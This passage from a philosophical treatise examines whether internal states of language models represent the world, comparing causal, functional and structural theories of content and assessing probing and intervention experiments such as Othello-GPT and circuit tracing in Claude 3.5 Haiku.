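Causal theories also have difficulty explaining error. In Fodor's problem, a state responds to dogs and to badly lit horses, and nothing in its causes makes the response to horses a mistake. Dretske's strict condition does not help, because it requires the probability of a dog, given the state, to be 1. If a horse sometimes triggers the state, that probability is less than 1, so the state does not carry the information that there is a dog even when there is one.

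Fodor's solution was to compare the two causal links. If dogs did not trigger the state, horses that look like dogs would not trigger it either, but dogs could still trigger it if horses did not. The state means "dog" because the link to horses depends on the link to dogs and not the other way round.

However, the same comparison seems to favour pixels over dogs. Dogs trigger the state only by producing certain patterns of pixels. If those patterns stopped triggering it, dogs would stop too, but the patterns would still trigger it if dogs came to look different. A defender of Fodor could reply that the patterns are endlessly varied and have nothing in common except that dogs produce them. In an artificial network, though, the weights determine exactly which inputs activate a state, so the set of patterns is well defined even if it is untidy.

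Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that correlation is not enough for representation. If it were, almost everything would be a representation, because every effect carries information about its cause. They also require the system to use the information, but this does not explain error. A system can use a state that responds to both dogs and badly lit horses, and that use does not determine whether responding to a horse is a mistake.

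### Functional theories

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Hearts exist today because pumping helped earlier animals to survive, and so pumping is their function and the sound is a by-product. Functional theories of content apply this idea to internal states. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a later blog post about their article, give two conditions for a state S to represent something, C:

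- S carries information about C, possibly through a long causal chain;
- evolution, learning or training selected S because carrying this information helped the system persist or reproduce.

The standard example is a frog that snaps at small dark things flying past. The habit persisted because those things were usually flies, which fed the frog's ancestors. If the frog snaps at a pellet, its internal state has failed to do what evolution selected it to do. The theory can therefore distinguish errors from successes. Dretske himself adopted a version of it in 1988.

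Functional theorists differ over where to look for the function. Ruth Millikan looks at the parts of the organism that use a state and asks what conditions had to hold for that use to succeed. Nicholas Shea looks at the processes that stabilise behaviour. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, lists the three that Shea accepts: natural selection, contribution to an individual's own survival, and learning from feedback.

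#### Whether training counts as selection

Training by error correction resembles learning from feedback. Unlike natural selection, which favours some of the variants that actually lived, it adjusts a single network, usually without competitors, according to how small changes *would* affect its error. One could object that no state in the network survived because of what it did.

On Shea's account, past success must explain why the system keeps a disposition, but the disposition need not have had competitors. If a state helps the network predict correctly, large changes to the weights that produce it would tend to increase the error, and further training tends to preserve it. Its success then helps explain why it persists, so training can count as selection in the relevant sense.

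Training does not give a function to every state it produces, because some are by-products. When one model passed a preference for owls to another, the preference was a side effect, as the sound of the heart is a side effect of pumping blood, because the second model was trained only to reproduce lists of numbers.

The theory may also make content too common. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, points out that engineers also tune simple controllers until they work. An oven's controller could then have a state whose function is to track temperature. A functional theorist can accept this, since the theory is not meant to identify minds, but it follows that content in a network is little evidence of the network's intelligence.

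#### Whether the function concerns the world or text

Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but few people have heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. On a functional theory, the training history determines which task it has.

In pre-training, the first and longest phase, the network learns to predict the next chunk of text. Williams argues that this stabilises a disposition to produce *probable* text, because predicting a common falsehood would not count as an error. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that prediction is the immediate function, but think that it may give internal states further functions that concern the world. The same situation can be described in many ways, so keeping track of situations can take less room than memorising descriptions.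 Their best example is a small model that learned to predict moves from records of Othello games and came to encode the board. They make this claim only for limited domains.

The parts of a system can have more specific functions than the whole. Natural selection favours survival, but a heart valve has the function of stopping blood from flowing backwards. A state could similarly have the function of tracking the board even though training rewards only predictions. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the training records follow the rules of the game and so never conflict with the board. By contrast, texts about Poland can all be wrong about it. Pre-training would reward a state that tracked what people write about Poland's capital just as well as one that tracked the capital itself.

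Later training provides a better argument. People compare pairs of answers, often for accuracy, and the developers adjust the model to favour the preferred ones. One common method, direct preference optimisation, uses this error formula:

error = −log σ(β[log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))]).

Here w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, p is the model's current probability for an answer, and p₀ is its probability before this phase. The constant β controls how strongly the model is held near its earlier behaviour, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

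Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.3 and "Sydney" 0.6, and a rater prefers "Canberra". With β = 1, the error starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.22 if training reverses the two probabilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such training selects internal states because they carry information about the world that makes answers accurate. A model can still make mistakes after training, since a state can have a function without always performing it.

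But the formula contains only the rater's preference and has no term for the city of Canberra. If the rater had mistakenly preferred "Sydney", training would have pushed the model toward that answer. The frog's case is importantly different, because a pellet does not nourish a frog even if everyone believes it is a fly.

Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026) bases a broader objection on this difference. He argues that functional theories gained their credibility from animals selected for feeding and fleeing, while language models are selected for producing adequate language and derive their connection with the world from human raters. He holds that real grounding lies in an organism's own encounters with the world, and concludes that no test conducted in language can detect it. His conclusion about tests depends on this theory of grounding, but his point about raters does not.

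A defender of content about the world can reply that careful raters check the facts, so the facts help explain the raters' preferences. This reply works only where the raters can find out the truth. Where they all share the same mistake, training selects for agreement with that mistake. The defender therefore has to argue the case separately for each subject, depending on how the raters judged it.

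Jumbly Grindrod raised a different objection in 2024. Pre-training produces most of a model's impressive abilities, so he found it odd that a comparatively small later phase should determine whether the model has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate, since simple animals can have states with content. This seems right, but it also means that a model's performance isn't direct evidence of content.

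#### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact physical duplicate of him. This "Swampman" would behave like Davidson but have no past. On a functional theory, his states have no functions and therefore no content, at least at first. Critics find this conclusion absurd, because Swampman would seem to recognise Davidson's friends and talk about philosophy.

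Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar case with two language models. One is trained normally. The other receives random weights that happen to be identical to those of the trained model. They accept that only the trained model has grounded states, although even brief further training could start to give the other model's states functions. In a variant, the second model goes through pre-training alone and by luck ends up with the same weights. It has whatever content pre-training can provide, but lacks any that depends on later training.

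The two models would give the same results in every experiment on their internal states. So if a functional theory is correct, experimenters cannot determine content from the network alone and also need to know how it was trained. This doesn't refute the theory, since a forged banknote can be physically identical to a real one. But content, so understood, cannot explain any difference in what the two models do now. Ordinary copies of a model do not raise this problem, because training still explains why a copy in another data centre has the weights it has.

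### Structural theories

A map represents a country partly because the distances on it are proportional to distances on the ground. Structural theories extend this idea to internal states, which need not be arranged in space. If f assigns a place to each state, d is the distance between two activation vectors and D is the distance between two places, then a match in distance requires

d(a, b) = k · D(f(a), f(b))

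for every pair of states and some constant k. Other relations, such as similarity or order in time, can take the place of distance.

In an invented example, a network produces these vectors for the names of an island's three towns: Arden (1, 1, 1), Brook (2.8, 3.4, 1) and Cole (1, 1, 5).

| Pair | Distance on the island | Distance between vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Arden and Brook | 300 km | 3 |
| Arden and Cole | 400 km | 4 |
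| Brook and Cole | 500 km | 5 |

For Brook and Cole, the differences between the entries are 1.8, 2.4 and −4. Their squares add up to 25, so the distance is 5. The distances between the vectors therefore match those on the map, with k equal to one unit per 100 km, although no entry is a latitude or longitude.

The match matters only if the network uses it. Suppose a later layer compares distances, and the network correctly outputs Brook as the nearest town to Arden. If an experimenter changes Cole's vector to (1, 1, 3), its distance from Arden's vector falls to 2 and the network wrongly outputs Cole. So the network's success depends on the match between its states and the island.

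The place cells of rats are a well-known candidate from neuroscience. Each cell is especially active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In some models of how rats plan, the brain uses these connections to find a short route while the rat is standing still. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie have applied structural theories to artificial networks.

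Robert Cummins, another structural theorist, explains error by distinguishing what a representation depicts from its target, the thing the system applies it to. Someone who uses an accurate map of Paris to get around Lyon makes this kind of error.

The main objection is that structure alone leaves too many possible contents. The three vectors would equally well match train journeys of three, four and five hours, or an index of how rarely the towns' names occur together in texts. They also match a mirror image of the island, because distances do not distinguish east from west. Structural theorists therefore agree that a match can fix content only if the system exploits it.

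#### Williams on language models

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty for models trained on text with a thought experiment about an octopus. The octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and eventually replies in place of one islander. It has never encountered a coconut, so Bender and Koller argue that it can't know what "coconut" means. Anders Søgaard and others have replied that a model's states can match the structure of the world without direct contact with it.

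Williams considers whether such matches are enough. He discusses a study in which Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared language models' states for colour words with a standard three-dimensional map of perceived colours. They found a modest but statistically significant match, with words for similar colours tending to produce similar states. But people also use words for similar colours in similar ways. The models might exploit a match with this usage, in which case the match with the colours themselves would be a side effect.

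Williams therefore asks two questions about any proposed match. The first is whether the network's processing is sensitive to the relations among its states. Slight differences in colour among neurons might happen to match something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. The second is whether the match explains the system's success. Distances among the states of a frog's brain might match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but that would not help the frog catch flies.

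Some evidence suggests that language models meet the sensitivity condition. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that when a model named Poland's capital, certain layers added a particular vector that changed the predicted word from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts could change "China" to "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and in many others it made the right city more probable without making it the model's answer. Williams suggests that some models may compute the offset from a country's vector to its capital's and reuse it for other countries, but he calls this speculative.

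Success is harder to assess because it depends on the model's task. For this, Williams uses Shea's functional account. A pre-trained model succeeds when it assigns high probability to the text that follows, while a model further trained on human feedback can also succeed by giving true answers. Even a pre-trained model might use a match with the world as an intermediate step. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could first find a country's real capital and then change the answer.

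He proposes an experiment to test which match a model uses. Researchers would look for cases where the world and the texts differ. "Australia", for instance, probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". They would then adjust the model's states to fit either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs that are common in texts. If improving the fit with the real pairs helped the model more, this would be evidence that it uses the match with the world. "Helped" would mean better predictions of text for a pre-trained model, and more true answers for a model trained to be accurate.

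Existing experiments on maps inside language models change how closely the maps match real locations, but do not compare this with how closely they match word statistics. Williams concludes that learning only from text does not in principle prevent a model from representing the world, and that further experiments are needed to show whether any model does.

### What factual semantics could adopt

Causal, functional and structural theories are all compatible with Bunge's realism, because causes, training histories and structural matches exist whether or not anyone describes them. But each would change a different part of his scheme.

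A causal theory would replace presupposition 3, that signs designate constructs by convention, with a natural dependence of states on things. Factual semantics could not rely on a causal theory alone, because such a theory ties reference too closely to what actually triggers a state. Classical mechanics is about classical particles even if there are none, and particles that don't exist cannot cause anything. Factual semantics could still treat correlations as indicators of what a state might be about, just as it treats litmus paper as an indicator.

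A functional theory would replace presupposition 7, that someone lays down the interpretation map. A history of selection would fix the map instead, and researchers would have to reconstruct it from the training record. This keeps Bunge's separation of reference from truth, because a state can fail at its function. It fits less well with his view that a construct has a definite reference class, because selection may not settle whether the frog's state is about flies or about food, and any such uncertainty would carry over to compounds. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries about exact determinacy misguided in a scientific theory. They also suggest that a network's contents may not match any human concepts, in which case a state could refer to something that nobody has a construct for yet.

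A structural theory would change presupposition 5, that a theory represents some aspect of the world through its models, by replacing the theory with a set of internal states. This goes against Bunge's restriction of representation to constructs, but it fits presupposition 6 well, since a structural match can be partial and can improve. A structural match does not replace presupposition 7. Laplace's equation describes both gravitational and electrostatic fields, and the three vectors match both distances and journey times, so something else has to determine which of these the structure is about.

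Factual semantics could therefore combine the functional and structural theories. The history of selection would determine which part of the world a set of states is about, and the structural match would determine how well the states represent it. But for a network trained only to predict text, that part of the world might be the text itself. Written words are physical things too, so realism alone gives no reason to think that the network's states are about cities rather than sentences that mention them.

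## How experiments test whether an internal state represents something

Theories of content try to explain what would make an internal state represent Paris, but a researcher studying a particular network also needs to know what to measure. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) develops experimental tests for three conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept.

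### Information, use and error

On Harding's account, a pattern of activity represents a property of the input if it meets these conditions:

- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the state could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly for some input.

She illustrates them with BERT, a language model from 2018. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explains that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. The explanation could be true only if some state in BERT represents words as nouns or verbs and can represent a word incorrectly.

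Probes test for information. If Z is the property and h the internal state, the information that one carries about the other is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z, in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. Suppose half the words in a test are nouns and half are verbs, so that H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, its average error is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The remaining uncertainty cannot exceed this error, so the state carries at least 0.85 bits about the word's class.

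Information in this sense is easy to find, because the original text carries at least as much of it as any state computed from the text, and a powerful enough probe could compute the word's class itself. Harding therefore counts only probes that plausibly resemble the way later layers might read the state. She suggests that they should usually be linear and no larger than necessary. Even such a probe's success only indicates that the state encodes the word's class, because the probe will also succeed if the state encodes something else that correlates with the researchers' labels.

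To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers reduce that information in the model's internal state, as measured by all the plausible probes, and leave the rest of the state unchanged. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information. This is difficult because one state can carry information about many properties. To fill the gap in "The man with the children … at us", a model may need to encode both that "man" is singular and that "man" is the subject. If an intervention erased both, a wrong answer would not show which one the model had used. Harding's safeguard is to check that probes for the property not being tested give nearly the same readings before and after the intervention.

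She describes two further interventions for misrepresentation, which she calls *modify* and *correct*. In the BERT example, researchers could change the state at "waltzes" until the probes output "noun". If the model then accepted the sentence, that would support the explanation of its mistake.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts conditions much like the first two but drops the third. He requires that a state carry information about a feature, that the system be able to use this information, that using it enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state play a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it persists through small changes in circumstances. He argues against a misrepresentation condition on the grounds that whether a representation is correct does not by itself explain whether behaviour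 succeeds. For example, a driver whose map of Toronto is right only about the highways does fine if she stays on them, while someone who consistently misreads an accurate map gets lost.

These examples show that how a system uses a representation matters as well as its accuracy. They do not show that a state could represent something without being able to get it wrong, and the highway map is a representation that is wrong about the side streets. Factual semantics has a further reason to require that a representation can be wrong, because it separates what a construct refers to from whether the construct is true. A test for information cannot replace this requirement. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that Dretske's strict notion of information leaves no room for error, and the statistical notion that probes measure does not explain error.

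### Othello-GPT

The most thoroughly studied example is a small network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are filled at the start. Every move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. Because a disc may change colour many times, the list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

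Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network to continue such lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 entries, one for each square where a player can move, and it received no rules, no picture of a board and no information about which squares are neighbours. One version learned from about 140,000 games between human players, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves generated by a program. On new games, the move that the network rated most probable was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time for the first version and 0.01 per cent for the second, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

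Memorized games could not account for this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another version of the model on 20 million games from which they had excluded one opening. Its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02 per cent, although its training data lacked a quarter of the game tree.

They then trained probes to read from the internal state whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate, in per cent, that each type of probe reached in any layer. Guessing "empty" every time would give an error of about 47 per cent.

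| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on human games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

The untrained network shows how much a probe can recover from a state that training has not shaped. Linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Nonlinear probes did far better, but they may have been computing part of the board themselves, a worry that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises about the experiment.

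The interventions addressed this worry. Suppose three adjacent squares in a row hold a black disc, a white disc and no disc, and it is Black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because the white disc would then lie between two black ones. If the middle disc were black, that move would be illegal unless it enclosed white discs along another line. Li and colleagues made this kind of change inside the network by adjusting its internal state, in small steps and over several layers, until the probe's output for one square changed. If N moves were legal on the altered board, they took the network's N most probable moves and added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves left out.

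In 1,000 positions that can arise in play, the average was 0.12 errors with the altered state, compared with 2.68 with the original. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is especially good evidence that the network uses the state, since it could not have stored responses to boards that never occur. The altered states also behaved as misrepresentations should, because the predicted moves were wrong for the recorded game but right for the board that the probe read from the state.

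### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of linear probes depended on how the researchers had labelled the discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe for these labels classified 99.6 per cent of the squares correctly in its best layer, whereas linear probes for "black" and "white" never exceeded 75 per cent.

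The labels make such a difference because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour is then c = m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white.

| To move | Owner of the disc | m | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | player to move | 1 | 1 | black |
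| Black | opponent | −1 | 1 | white |
| White | player to move | 1 | −1 | white |
| White | opponent | −1 | −1 | black |

A linear probe that reads m and t can only compute a sum am + bt + k and check whether it is positive. To get both black rows right, a + b + k and −a − b + k must both be positive, so their sum, 2k, must be positive. To get both white rows right, −a + b + k and a − b + k must both be negative, so 2k must also be negative. No value of k satisfies both conditions. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply m by t, and the product is positive in the black rows and negative in the white rows. If the network encodes ownership and whose turn it is, this accounts for both of the original findings, and the nonlinear probe was partly converting ownership and turn into black or white.

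Ownership suits the network's task because the rule for legal moves, stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", is the same for both players. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) observes that people picture the board in black and white, whereas the network has to alternate between the two players' positions as the list of moves grows. Nanda and colleagues also found components that draw information only from every other move, as one would expect if the network computes ownership.

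Their interventions were also simpler. To change the owner of a disc, they added a multiple of the probe's direction to the state in each layer, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. To erase a disc, they added the direction for "empty", and the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

The researchers thus began with their own categories, "black" and "white", which were natural for anyone who had seen an Othello set. The poor linear results could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the network had no simple code for the board. In Bunge's terms, the researchers' interpretation map was a hypothesis, and a better one replaced it. Successful interventions had not exposed the problem. When Black is to move, turning a white disc black is the same change as turning an opponent's disc into one's own, so an intervention guided by either label should produce the same moves. The two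 sets of labels can be distinguished only by comparing states across turns.

"Mine" is also the investigators' word, short for "belongs to whoever moves next". "Empty" is more ambiguous. Nanda and colleagues found that the direction for an empty square is nearly opposite to the one the first layer adds when the square's name occurs in the list, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862 (−1 is exactly opposite). They conclude that "empty" encodes "not played". But a square outside the centre is empty exactly when its name is missing from the list, so the state could equally be about the board or the text.

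Ownership is better evidence of a code for the board, since no single move in the list reveals it. But the board is an unusual referent. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a list of moves is connected with a board by a convention that assigns each entry to a square and by a rule for updating the position. The program that generated the 20 million random games needed no physical board, and nobody played those games. The network's states therefore match an abstract structure, which for Bunge is a construct and not a thing. Othello-GPT shows that training on sequences can produce an internal model of the process that generates them, but it cannot show reference to concrete objects.

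### Later tests of the Othello result

A high probe score is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it a cruder code could achieve. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) sets a demanding floor for Othello: the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The score is then the share of the remaining distance that the probe covers,

(probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor were 0.80 and the ceiling 1, a probe with an accuracy of 0.95 would cover 75 per cent of the distance between them. On the network that Li and colleagues released, a linear probe for ownership reached an accuracy of 0.99 and covered 92 per cent of the distance between its floor and ceiling. Most of what the probe recovers beyond the floor must therefore reflect the flips, the hard part of tracking a game.

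The same paper reports a result that could help test for natural errors. When a player has no legal move, the turn passes to the opponent, but the list does not mark the pass. After a pass, 98.67 per cent of the network's predictions are legal, compared with 99.94 per cent overall. If the network's internal state reversed the discs' owners in some of these failures, and the predicted move would have been legal on the reversed board, the network would have misrepresented the position without an experimenter's intervention.

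Yuan and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that probes can pick up accidental correlations and reveal little about how information is arranged across a whole state. They trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. When trained on all the random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so the ability to predict legal moves does not depend on one architecture. They then looked for a linear transformation that would turn one model's states into another's, after which the similarity between the two models' states ranged from about 69 to 97 per cent. In the two best models, the squares encoded most similarly also tended to be neighbours on the board.

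The similarity between models' states is not stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier experiments, although Yuan and Søgaard consider it so. They computed the similarity scores on models trained on only 20,000 games. Two of these, Bart and Mistral, reached a similarity of 97.2 per cent on the random games, although about a third of their top predictions there were illegal. Two models can evidently have very similar states before either has mastered the rules. As with the Platonic representation hypothesis, alignment also does not establish what the states represent, and without interventions it provides no evidence that the models use what they share.

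*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) poses a more serious challenge. It trained existing networks a little further on small sets of arbitrary new outputs and examined how they extended these outputs to other games. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should tend to treat such lists alike in a new task. The Othello networks did not, even though nearly all the moves they had predicted in the original task were legal.

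This result limits what follows from the interventions but does not invalidate them, since they concern the original task. Harding's conditions are relative to a task, so she can say that the network represents the board for the purpose of predicting legal moves. Yetman objects to this restriction because a map of Toronto should help with any journey through the city, and by that standard the board in Othello-GPT is a rather poor map.

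The network's representation of the board is not its only resource for predicting legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier research as finding that the network first updates the board and then derives the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut that doesn't use the complete board could work. Changing the board represented in the internal state still changed the predictions in these end games, with an average of 0.112 errors, which suggests that the network combines the two methods.

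### Places and dates in language models

Researchers can list every possible state in Othello, but they have no such list for a model trained on ordinary text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for something comparable in Llama 2, a family of open language models. They ran the models on place names and fitted linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They did the same with dates, such as the years when historical figures died. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model explained about 91 per cent of the variation in location.

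That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a state encoding only the country would already allow a good score. Distances between continents are much greater than distances within most countries. Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this by leaving whole regions out when they fitted the probes. The probes did worse on the missing regions but still clearly better than chance, so the states seem to contain some geographic information beyond which country a place is in.

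The investigators again chose latitude and longitude, but here a linear probe could not have shown that choice to be wrong. If a linear probe can read latitude and longitude, it can also read any weighted sum of the two, such as distance along a line from south-west to north-east. Its success therefore does not show which coordinates the network relies on, if it relies on any.

Researchers soon tested whether models use such states. In *More than Correlation*, Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) altered spatial information inside two older models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, which affected their word prediction and their performance on a task that required geography. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui (2024) found directions that encode numeric properties such as a person's year of birth. The further they moved the state along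 the direction, the later the year the model gave.

The second experiment is more informative because the answers changed in the order we would expect if the state had the proposed content, and merely damaging the state would be unlikely to have this effect. We would need an experiment like the one Williams proposed for capitals to decide whether the direction is about when people were born or about the years that texts associate with their names.

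### From Dallas to Austin

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have used a stored association between Dallas and Austin, or it could have first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital.

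To find out, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model, in which extracted features stand in for part of the original computation, and traced how the features influenced each other on this prompt. They grouped related features by hand and labeled each group. One path ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then, together with features for capitals, to "Austin". Another ran more directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model seemed to use both the inference and the association.

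The researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and inserted the "California" features that had been active on a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Features for other places also produced the matching capitals, though the researchers had to insert the features more strongly when the place was not an American state.

Like the exchange of "spider" for "ant" with the Jacobian lens, this swap changes an intermediate step and leaves the question unchanged. If the "Texas" features only prepared the word "Austin", there would be no reason for "California" features from another prompt to work in the same place in the computation. They did work, which suggests that later layers use this part of the internal state to determine which U.S. state's capital to produce. As with the spider, the features could still be about a topic in written English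 rather than the place.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, its features leave some of the activity unexplained, and the method does not explain how the model selects which earlier words to use. They also simplified the diagrams considerably. The swap matters because it tests one claim from the diagram on the original model, but it does not confirm the rest of the diagram or show that the model answers other two-step questions the same way.

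### Representation or memorized patterns

The direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" is the kind of process sceptics have in mind when they say language models only repeat patterns from their training data. Yetman interprets them as claiming that a model works like a look-up table, which stores inputs with suitable outputs and retrieves an output rather than generating it. A multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 does not contain the answer to 13 × 12. He argues that if models succeed on inputs unlike those they were trained on, look-up cannot fully explain their success.

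His first example is Othello-GPT's success after training without one of the four openings. The second is a study by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022), who gave a language model 60 pairs of numerical colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum and asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time. They then reassigned the names so that the pairs were new but the relations among the colours stayed the same. The model did about as well, at 36 per cent, but scored 13 per cent when the names were reassigned at random. Memorized pairs would not have helped in the rearranged version, so the model must have used something about the relations.

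A sceptic could say that models retrieve approximate matches instead of using representations. A translation program that has never processed "kitty", for example, might still translate it correctly because the word shares pairs of letters with "kitten". Yetman answers that such a program does use representations, because it compares inputs with stored representations of their features. The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry compressed image of the web, and Yetman similarly replies that compression may be how a model forms representations.

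If stored letter pairs are enough for representation, the conclusion that language models have representations is weaker than it first appears, and few sceptics would need to deny it. Yetman explicitly leaves open whether models represent the world or only features of text.

A system that doesn't use a look-up table may not use representations either, as Yetman's example of a driver called Maha shows. On her way home she has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. If she arrives with them, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road or followed a habit of turning right that happens to work in that town. If she fails, she may still have had a map but met a closed road. Yetman concludes that behaviour alone cannot establish whether a system uses representations, so he turns to probes and interventions.

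The argument is therefore strongest for Othello-GPT, where researchers have done both. Yetman's main example of an intervention on a large language model is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers fixed it at ten times its usual strength, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can drive what the model writes. Harding's test, which removes the information and checks whether the model performs worse, would give better evidence of what the feature does at its ordinary strength. The Dallas experiment, which Yetman does not discuss, comes closer to providing the evidence he needs for his conclusion. It also supports his more modest claim that representation explains only part of what language models do, since the model used the stored association alongside the inference.

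### What a failed intervention shows

Suppose researchers train a probe to detect a property from a model's internal state, then change the state so that the probe's reading changes. If the model's output stays the same, the simplest explanation is that the state contains the information but the model does not use it.

Removing a state may leave the output unchanged because the model has a second source for the same information. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike happen at once, either of which would have been enough. He proposes rerunning the model and removing one cause at a time. This is not quite sufficient, because removing either of two irrelevant states would also change nothing, so researchers also have to remove both together. If the output changes only then, each state was a backup for the other. If it still does not change,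 either neither state matters or the model has a third source.

When Li and colleagues changed how one layer of Othello-GPT encoded a disc, the next layer could restore the original encoding because it also received information from earlier, unaltered states. They had to repeat the change in successive layers to make it last. If they had changed only one layer, they might have concluded that the network did not use its encoding of the board.

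An intervention may also fail because the researchers changed the wrong thing. A probe for one property can succeed by detecting another that usually accompanies it, so moving the state along the probe's direction may not change what the later layers use. The failure is then evidence against the researchers' label, but the state may still represent something else, described by a construct they have not yet tried.

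## Whether there is one correct interpretation of a network

When researchers relabelled the discs in Othello-GPT as "mine" and "yours", they assumed that one set of labels could fit the network better than another. Bunge makes the same assumption about theories, since he treats an interpretation map as a hypothesis, which can be right or wrong. Two arguments from twentieth-century philosophy challenge this assumption. According to both, the same structure fits many subject matters, so structure alone cannot determine which one is correct. Machine-learning researchers have since proved a similar result about networks.

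### Newman and Putnam

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that physics reveals only the structure of the world. In his view, we know how the causes of our perceptions are arranged, but not what they are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing.

A device with three states shows the problem. Each press of a button moves it from A to B, from B to C, or from C back to A. Here are two ways to interpret it:

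| State of the device | A traffic light | A farmer's field |
|---|---|---|
| A | green | wheat |
| B | amber | beans |
| C | red | fallow |

Both mappings preserve the order of the states, so nothing inside the device makes it a model of the light rather than the field. Three of the six ways to pair the states with the colours also preserve the order, so the device's structure does not even determine which colour A stands for. A could be amber, for example, if B were red and C were green.

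Traffic lights and fields at least change in this order, but Newman's objection doesn't require even that. We can define a relation R that holds from a teapot to the Moon, from the Moon to Lima, from Lima to the teapot, and in no other case. In mathematics any set of pairs counts as a relation, so R gives these three objects the same structure as the device. We can do the same for any structure, given enough objects. So if physicists knew only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, they would know only how many objects the world contains. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

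Hilary Putnam applied similar reasoning to whole theories in *Models and Reality* (1980). Suppose scientists had an ideal theory, which was consistent and agreed with every possible observation. Realists think it could still be false, because its terms refer to particular things and it might be wrong about them. But a consistent theory has a model in the logician's sense. If the world has enough objects, we can choose a model of the right size, pair its members with those objects, and interpret the theory's terms as referring to the paired objects, which makes the theory true. Putnam asked what could make this interpretation the wrong one.

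His later book *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) has a simpler version. If we let "Paris" denote Rome and "Rome" denote Paris, and adjust every predicate to compensate, then "is the capital of" holds between Rome and France, and between Paris and Italy. "Paris is the capital of France" is still true, and every other sentence keeps its truth value too. The truth values of sentences therefore cannot determine what their words refer to.

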